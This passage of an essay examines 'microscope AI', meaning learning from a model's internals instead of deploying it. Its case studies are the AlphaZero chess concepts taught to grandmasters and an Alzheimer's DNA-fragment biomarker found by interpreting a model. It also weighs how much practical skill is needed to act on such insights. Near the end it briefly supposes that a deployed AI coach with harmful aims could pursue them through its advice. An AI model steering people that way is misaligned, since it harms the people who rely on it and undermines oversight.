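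The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the activation patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave a better fit. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

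A concept counts as novel here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. A grandmaster might already know such an idea but rarely get the chance to play it. The novelty filter therefore helps choose what to show experts, but only they can say whether an idea is new to them.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The four experts were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best chess players. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

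The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They did not say which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

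The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that error seems too small. Given how many scores rose and fell, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it comes from only four people.

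The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but think such experienced players would be less prone to it because they already look for unusual ideas. When the researchers taught the computer student, they included a comparison with random positions. A similar comparison for the grandmasters, using AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, would have made it clearer what the grandmasters had learned.

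The scores may understate how much the players understood. In their written comments on the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have learned the concept but still relied on more familiar strategies. If so, learning to recognise an idea did not immediately give them the judgment to rely on it. The study tested them only on puzzles, so we don't know whether they played better in games afterwards.

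### Concepts without a description

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

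In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn advance in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but later solved two of four new ones.

The grandmasters could explain individual moves well. One wrote that the queen move kept an enemy knight off an important square, protected a pawn and would help with the later advance. But it is hard to say what concept this puzzle shares with the bishop puzzle. Schut and colleagues described it as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and limit the opponent's plans, and admitted that this might not capture it fully. They also measured how it related to concepts that already had names, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces, though these describe it only roughly.

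The method finds weights and example positions for a concept but doesn't describe the concept in words. The grandmasters therefore had to learn from examples, as people do with ostensive knowledge, which someone has to show them. Chess coaches often teach this way too, by giving pupils a set of puzzles on one theme.

We can't conclude that these concepts are impossible to put into words. The researchers used examples partly to avoid the risk of explaining the concepts badly, and they did not test whether a careful written explanation would have worked as well. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) treats translating a concept into a form people can understand as a separate stage, after finding it and checking that it affects the model's behaviour. In the chess study, the grandmasters did much of that translation themselves.

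Examples did not always teach players the concept. One concept involved using extra space on the board instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn. In an early puzzle on this concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but not the whole plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the same player considered the right move but rejected it because one reply seemed to let Black keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept and might have needed more examples.

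The researchers recruited top grandmasters because they thought only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn what lay just beyond it. A club player given the same positions and continuations might have learned very little.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Researchers studying a medical model have also found a pattern that is much easier to put into words. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built the model, Pleiades, to analyse DNA and the chemical marks on it. Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) report in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* that it detected Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy. But they could not tell from its accuracy which features of the DNA it was using.

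Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a model to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. It worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company, to study the detector, and Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the detector analysed the fragments.

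Goodfire first checked what information it could recover from the model's activations, and found that they accurately encoded each fragment's length and number of methyl groups, a type of chemical mark. But a model can contain information without using it. Goodfire therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each, and traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine of them accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.

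The researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most, because earlier studies had linked them to Alzheimer's. Scientists already used fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

When Goodfire plotted the model's activations against the length of DNA fragments, they followed a U-shaped curve whose shape changed noticeably at around 167 base pairs (the units of DNA). Cells wrap their DNA around clusters of protein, and 167 base pairs is about the length of one wrapping and the short link next to it. Someone who did not know about the wrapping could have seen the change without realising that it might be important.

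Goodfire then tested whether fragment length was useful without the original model. It calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 possible signals. It kept the 11 that were most consistently useful when the data was repeatedly resampled, and combined them in a simple statistical formula.

In a separate group of 25 people, the formula had an AUROC of 0.78, meaning it had a 78 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing would give 0.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.56 to 0.95. A similar formula using only the chemical marks had an AUROC of 0.55, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.79. Combining fragment length with the chemical marks and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the AUROC to 0.84.

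Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalizes better to new patients than the signals researchers used before. This may be right, but 25 people are too few to be confident. The formula did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it doesn't just detect brain disease in general.

### From a finding to a medical test

The Alzheimer's finding is explicit knowledge. Patients' blood seems to contain an unusual pattern of DNA fragment lengths, and the formula can be written out in full. Using it still takes skill. Technicians have to collect the blood, extract the DNA and sequence it in a way that preserves the chemical marks. Statisticians have to allow for differences between laboratories and batches of samples, which Goodfire partly did by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing raw lengths between people.

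The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's could also come from how researchers collected the data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the disease only because it is related to something else. This is a general problem with learning from models. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher could describe exactly what such a model had learned without learning anything about fish.

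Finding out why fragment lengths differ in Alzheimer's would require laboratory experiments, which Goodfire says were beyond the scope of its work. It says tests on larger groups of patients are under way, but no results appear to be public yet. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* explains that Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test particular ones experimentally and move towards approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Studying the model therefore saved work by suggesting which signal to test first.

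If fragment length reliably identified patients in large and varied groups, doctors could use it as a diagnostic test without knowing why it worked. A treatment would probably need much more biological research. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente also hopes to design treatments and is building another model to look for possible drug targets in cells related to microglia, the brain's immune cells.

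On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the Alzheimer's result the first major finding in natural science from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. That claim counts the finding as major before larger studies have confirmed it. Researchers had already learned from smaller models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2022 study of an image model that revealed previously unknown features of a cell's shape, which helped predict the proteins that immune cells make.

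### How far microscope AI has come

These projects are early forms of microscope AI, which means learning from a model's internal workings instead of deploying it. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues conclude that current methods already make some versions of this possible, depending on what people want to learn, and they give the AlphaZero study as an example. Neural networks can find complicated patterns in more data than a person could examine, but until recently scientists had few ways to learn what those patterns were.

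According to the review, most scientists still cannot use microscope AI, because they would need to understand machine learning and interpretability and also know their own field well enough to recognise an important new pattern. Few people have all these skills. The Alzheimer's project combined them through a collaboration between two companies, and the chess project did so by recruiting grandmasters. Some of this expertise is probably tacit, so a shortage of tacit knowledge can cause delay before anyone has an insight to act on. Sharkey and colleagues expect access to improve as researchers automate more of the work.

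The people doing this research also overlap. Tom McGrath, for example, worked on both AlphaZero studies, is an author of the review and now works at Goodfire. Fewer independent groups therefore support the results than the number of publications might suggest, though this does not make the results wrong.

Berger-Wolf and her colleagues have since extended the approach by testing whether sparse autoencoders could find patterns that nobody had specified in advance. Using ecological photographs, they recovered fine anatomical details of animals or plants without labels for the parts. This was a useful test of the method because they could check the results against known anatomy, but a previously unknown pattern would be harder to confirm.

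AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* describes ProtoMech, a method for tracing the calculations inside protein models, which a major machine learning conference accepted in 2026. The researchers use it to find the parts of a protein that matter for its function. They hope biologists can do some of their early exploration this way, because laboratory trials have long limited the speed of research. But AMIR Lab says the important change, from interpreting a model to making scientific discoveries, is still to come.

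Goodfire is also working with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to look for new signs of disease in models of DNA. Goodfire says these models may contain biological patterns nobody yet understands. If the researchers find such a pattern, they will have to work out what it means and check it in patients, as Prima Mente is doing with fragment length.

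## Whether insight read out of a model would need the same practical learning

Laboratories could measure DNA fragment lengths with skills they already have, but the grandmasters had to practise on puzzles before they could use any of AlphaZero's ideas. Neither case settles what would happen if researchers read out something more ambitious, such as a way to make a new material. The history of lasers, weapons and factories suggests that people would first need a period of practical learning. The argument for this has five premises:

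1. Interpretability gives people statements or examples, not skills.
2. Acting on those statements or examples takes skill that they do not contain.
3. People get such skill by practising or from someone who already has it.
4. When a model's insight is new, nobody has the skill yet.
5. People start to learn the skill only after they have understood the insight, so the learning adds to the total time.

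If all five are true, there will be a delay between understanding an insight and using it, even if interpretability works perfectly. No published work appears to make the whole argument, though several authors defend or dispute parts of it. Nobody has tested it directly either, so both sides draw much of their case from studies of how people learned from other people.

### Statements and examples instead of skills

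Studies of models have so far produced results that people can read, such as the puzzles from the AlphaZero study and the formula from the Alzheimer's study. *Glyph* (2026) presents a system that finds concepts in models of clinical data and describes them in words. Among its descriptions of concepts linked to future disease, 88.6 per cent of those for radiology reports passed a test of how well they distinguished one concept from others. The developers had expected a high rate because the reports already describe clinical findings in words. At two other sites, 76.6 and 86.7 per cent of the interpretations held up. Such a description may tell a doctor what to look for on a scan, but she still has to be able to see it.

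Interpretability might eventually produce code that a computer can run, which would be better than a description. Olah hoped to turn networks into code that people can understand. If researchers read out code for balancing a bicycle, it might steer a robot without anybody having to practise. Practical learning therefore seems unnecessary for tasks that a machine can do by itself. A person who has to do the task by hand would still need it, and using the code to control a robot is closer to deploying the model than to learning from it.

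### How much the insight leaves out

Using a new theorem takes hardly any laboratory skill. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which language models edit mathematical proofs and a program checks every change. Its most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Other mathematicians can use these results in their own proofs without learning how the agent found them. Similarly, most people who run a computer program could not have written it.

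A new material or chemical process may need much more practical learning. The insight might include a recipe and the reason it should work, but not how fast to cool the mixture or which impurity would ruin it.

Part of the difference is how hard it is to find out whether you have succeeded. In 1976 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued against Polanyi that people can work on a problem without tacit knowledge if they have a way to generate candidate solutions and a test for recognising a correct one. A computer can check a candidate proof quickly, so it can try a great many. Testing a new material might take weeks, and a failure may not show whether the idea or the workmanship was at fault. Chuma and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, the strongest systems decide what to try using judgments that nobody can state. They argue that the test has moved the tacit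 part into the machine instead of removing it.

A model might also have learned the practical details, in which case researchers could read them out along with the insight. If it had trained on notebooks, sensor readings and videos from many laboratories, it could have picked up details that the people working there never noticed. If the Moscow physicists had recorded the length of the thread with every measurement of sapphire, even a simple analysis might have shown that short threads worked better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models could also help put implicit ideas into explicit language.

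This is probably the best reason to doubt that an insight must come without the know-how to use it. But a model can learn only from details that left some trace in its data. *Notes2Skills* (2026) describes a way to turn scientists' laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI agents, and does not claim to recover expertise that the scientists never recorded.

Georgescu and Narayanamurti write in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that scientists rarely record their failures. A model trained on scientific papers would therefore learn what worked but much less about how or why. They accept that people could write down or film some of what the papers leave out. To help settle the matter, they suggest training one model only on what worked and another on failures as well, then giving both the same test.

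### Whether the model has the know-how itself

Philosophers disagree about whether a neural network can have tacit knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which a system tacitly knows a rule if the right kind of internal structure causes its behaviour to fit the rule. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this definition, but Budding argues that language models can.

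Even if Budding is right, the knowledge may be about the wrong task. A model that predicts which materials will be strong may have learned nothing about how to make them. A network trained for microscope AI only models data and has never carried out an experiment. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) identifies this separation from experimental reality as one of the basic limits of current AI systems for science.

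AlphaZero was different because it had practised what the grandmasters wanted to improve at, by playing a huge number of games. Its preferred continuations therefore showed them both an idea and how to follow it up. One reader of Georgescu and Narayanamurti's essay argued similarly, in the comments published by the Cosmos Institute, that in mathematics and programming a machine can try something, see it fail and try again, so nobody has to write the tacit knowledge down first. A model that has only read about chemistry cannot do this. The chess study may therefore make insights look easier to use than they would be in a laboratory.

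A model may also lack the judgment that experts form together. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins asked a group of gravitational-wave physicists about a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. One physicist called it professionally done, but they all chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper resembled other eccentric papers attacking relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such choices mostly through conversations in small groups, which language models cannot currently access.

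People would face similar choices about a model's insights. If researchers read out a hundred possible findings, somebody would have to decide which deserve months of work. The physicists' clues would not help, because a pattern in a network has no author with a reputation and did not appear in a journal.

### Where people would get the skill

The third premise leaves out equipment that can make a skill unnecessary, such as the PCR machine. But engineers usually need practical experience to develop such equipment.

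Software offers a more serious challenge. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperRepro, an AI agent that writes programs from research papers that leave out many necessary details. It searches the code of related papers for parts to reuse or adapt. It then runs its own version and corrects it using the errors and results. Finally, it looks for practices common to groups of similar papers. On 40 recent papers, its programs' performance differed from that of the originals by an average of 10.04 per cent.

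Li and colleagues say that PaperRepro recovers all three of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, but they change what the terms mean. They call knowledge somatic if the agent can work it out only by running the code, even though running code doesn't involve a body. They also define tacit knowledge as the decisions the agent cannot make from the paper alone but can make with the extra code and test runs. This definition leaves out the hardest cases, which are the decisions the agent never recovers.

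PaperRepro also learns partly by practising. It needs no expert to teach it, and it can find out that a program has failed without using up any materials. A biologist has to wait to see whether a culture survives. The novices in the Cambridge trial who learned to grow cells without a teacher also had to practise in a laboratory.

### Whether anybody has the skill already

Existing skills often carry over to new tasks, as they seem to have done in the move from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Collins and Thorne call a science "hypernormal" when its researchers agree so completely about procedures that progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason machines should not contribute to it. An insight that fitted the field's usual procedures would presumably need little new skill. But plasmid preparation varied from one laboratory to another,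 so molecular biologists may agree less about procedures than Collins and Thorne suggest.

The premise is therefore more plausible if it is narrowed to the claim that nobody has the new part of the skill. The size of that part depends on how far the insight departs from current practice and on the absorptive capacity of the people who want to use it.

A model's insight has one disadvantage that human discoveries usually lack: no person has ever used it. Unlike the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists, people working from a model's insight would have nobody to visit or telephone, and might not know whether the thing could be done at all.

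Mathematicians have already faced a mild form of this problem. In July 2026, somebody announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Fable, an AI model, had helped to find it. The counterexample can be checked with a brief calculation, but the mathematician Terence Tao said that, as presented, it looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own explanation of it as an exercise. Tao also said that people who get results from AI often cannot answer questions about them or give talks, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Chuma and colleagues call such results "rootless explicit knowledge", because no human holds them tacitly.

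The counterexample came from ordinary use of a model, not from studying its internal workings, but a reader who wants to build on it has the same difficulty. Tao's exercise suggests that a skilled person can sometimes supply what is missing without a discoverer to ask, though the result he worked with was easy to check. Some of the trouble he described is social, since researchers hold back promising questions for fear that someone will use AI to answer them first.

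Another reader of Georgescu and Narayanamurti's essay objected that they had confused tacit knowledge with the need for exploration and trial and error. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison with lasers and factories. If nobody has a skill, there is no tacit knowledge to pass on, and the people who want the skill have to do ordinary experimental research. Studies of technology transfer measured how hard it was to acquire skills that somebody already had. Reinvention is a closer comparison, but people who reinvent a lost technique know that it once worked. Other things being equal, we might expect a new skill to take longer to develop than an existing skill takes to transfer or a lost one takes to reinvent.

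### Practising before understanding is complete

People can start to practise before they fully understand an insight, and they may come to understand it through practice. The TEA laser worked before its inventors could explain it, and the grandmasters improved without a description of the concepts. When a new process fails at one temperature and works at another, a laboratory learns about the process as well as its own technique.

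The last premise therefore does not always hold. Some of the practical learning can happen during the work of understanding, so the total delay is shorter than the two added together.

The overlap is limited, because a team needs some idea of what to try. Some insights may also take a long time to understand even roughly. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret until they reached about human level, and then to start using concepts that were still clear-cut but alien to people. Hubinger thought people might still be able to follow these concepts with AI assistance.

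Starting early also carries a risk for microscope AI in particular. A team that acts on a finding it only half understands has to take more of it on trust, so it is less likely to notice if the model has learned a coincidental pattern, as image models did when they recognised fish by the fingers holding them.

### An invented example

Suppose a team reads out of a model how to make a new coating and needs 26 weeks to understand the finding. Each attempt to make the coating then takes 3 weeks and has the same chance of success, p. On average the team needs 1/p attempts, so the expected total is 26 + 3/p weeks. The table shows this total for two values of p, and how it changes if the team understands the finding in half the time or starts its attempts at week 10.

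| | 5 per cent chance per attempt | 30 per cent chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding first, then attempts | 26 + 60 = 86 weeks | 26 + 10 = 36 weeks |
| Understanding takes half as long | 13 + 60 = 73 weeks | 13 + 10 = 23 weeks |
| Attempts start at week 10, with the same odds | 10 + 60 = 70 weeks | 10 + 10 = 20 weeks |

Missing skill accounts for only part of the time spent on attempts. If each attempt takes three weeks, a newcomer with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would need 60 weeks on average, while a practised team with a 30 per cent chance would need 10. The lack of skill therefore adds 50 weeks.

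Halving the time needed to understand the finding saves either team 13 weeks, which is 36 per cent of the practised team's total but only 15 per cent of the newcomer's. Even if the newcomer understood the finding instantly, it would still need 60 weeks of attempts on average. Better interpretability tools would therefore help most in fields where people already have most of the skill.

Starting at week 10 saves 16 weeks if a partial understanding gives the same odds as a full one. The practised team would then have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding by week 25, before it fully understood what it had made. If attempts made without a full understanding always fail and the team learns nothing from them, starting early saves no time. But if five early failures raised the newcomer's later odds from 5 to 10 per cent, its expected total would fall from 86 weeks to 26 + 30 = 56.

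Constant odds are unrealistic because they imply that a team never learns from failure. Suppose instead that the newcomer's chance of success starts at 5 per cent and rises by five percentage points after each failed attempt. The newcomer would then need only about 5.3 attempts on average, or 16 weeks, and the total would be 42 weeks.

Repeated failure can also mean that a laboratory has a fault that practice alone won't fix. Suppose half of all laboratories have a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt, while the other half have an unnoticed fault, such as an impure ingredient, that makes success impossible. After five failures and no successes, the chance that a laboratory has the fault is about 86 per cent. It needs to look for the fault instead of repeating the procedure more carefully.

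Newcomers would also vary widely around these averages. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, about half would succeed within 14 attempts, but one in ten would still have failed after 45 attempts, or more than two and a half years.

### An AI coach or a robot

An AI coach that doubled the newcomer's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent would save 30 weeks, which is more than instant understanding would save. The same doubling would save the practised team only 5 weeks, by raising its chance from 30 to 60 per cent. If such a coach worked, it could therefore remove much of the delay for the people who need skill most.

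The novice trials do not show that a coach would have this much effect at the bench. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) were sceptical. One had tried to use ChatGPT to repair a robot at field sites in deserts and on volcanoes, but found it hard to explain the mechanical problem to the model. Another said AI could help draft parts of a protocol but could not plan a whole experiment, because it did not know how the stations in the laboratory fitted together.

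These are opinions about the tools those scientists had used. A later system with cameras and a plan of the laboratory might do better, and a room's layout is easy to document. A coach would have more trouble with whatever is new about the insight, because it would have no record of anyone putting that part into practice. It could teach a beginner to keep a culture sterile and suggest what to try next, but the team would still have to find out which suggestions worked.

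Help from AI may also leave people with less skill of their own. Chuma and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who routinely used AI for a few months to look for growths in the bowel. Afterwards, they found fewer growths when they worked without it. In another study, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. An AI coach might therefore help a team reach its first success sooner but make it harder for the team to carry on alone, though neither study tested this.

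Robots could also save time by making many attempts at once. If ten robots each make an independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed in about 40 per cent of rounds. The expected time for attempts falls from 60 weeks to about seven and a half. This works only if the attempts are independent, and an impure ingredient shared by all ten, for example, could spoil them all.

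Georgescu and Narayanamurti expect that robots will have to learn laboratory skills by practising, as doctoral students do. But engineers can copy what one robot has learned to others of the same design, so only the first needs the full practice. Machines of the same design still differ in small ways, so a copied skill may need some adjustment.

### Microscope AI compared with deployed AI

Relying on such a coach could undermine the main reason for using microscope AI, which is safety. An advanced general model that watches an experiment and tells people what to do next is a deployed model, even if humans do all the work by hand. If it had harmful aims, it could pursue them through its advice. The team would also be relying on a model it might not understand, after spending 26 weeks reading knowledge out of a different one.

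Developers who deploy their models from the start may also get results sooner. Suppose a rival lets its model control robots that have a 30 per cent chance of making the coating on each attempt. Nobody has to understand the finding first, so the rival expects to succeed in 10 weeks. The microscope team would take 86 weeks if its staff are newcomers. With equally good robots it would take 36 weeks, and its remaining 26-week delay relative to the rival is the time it spent understanding the finding. Deployment does not remove the need for practice, because the rival's model still has to learn from experiments, as GPT-5 did for six months at Ginkgo.

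The microscope team may get some of this help from narrow tools. A machine that measures liquids, or a program that recognises contaminated cultures in photographs, does one job and doesn't need to make its own plans. In the example, narrow tools could shorten the 76-week gap by up to 50 weeks if they gave the newcomers the same odds as a practised team.

Narrow laboratory tools would probably close less of the gap in practice, because engineers can build them only for jobs they can specify in advance or have plenty of examples of. They could build one to measure liquids, but not to decide what to change after a strange result, and a new insight is likely to produce strange results. Narrow laboratory tools also don't shorten the 26 weeks of understanding.

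Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "performance competitiveness" for whether a proposal, if it succeeded, would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. By this standard, how much a delay matters depends on the job. A six-month delay matters little for a diagnostic test that doctors will use for decades, but it could matter a great deal for a treatment during an epidemic.

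Olah thought that developers might be able to keep to microscopes for quite some time if they had very good interpretability tools and the largest group of developers had a strong lead over the next. In the invented example, a group that was a year ahead would keep its lead after a delay of 26 weeks but not after one of 76. Delays would add up if discoveries built on one another. If people had to use each of three findings before they could discover the next, three delays of 26 weeks would total 78 weeks, which is longer than the group's lead.
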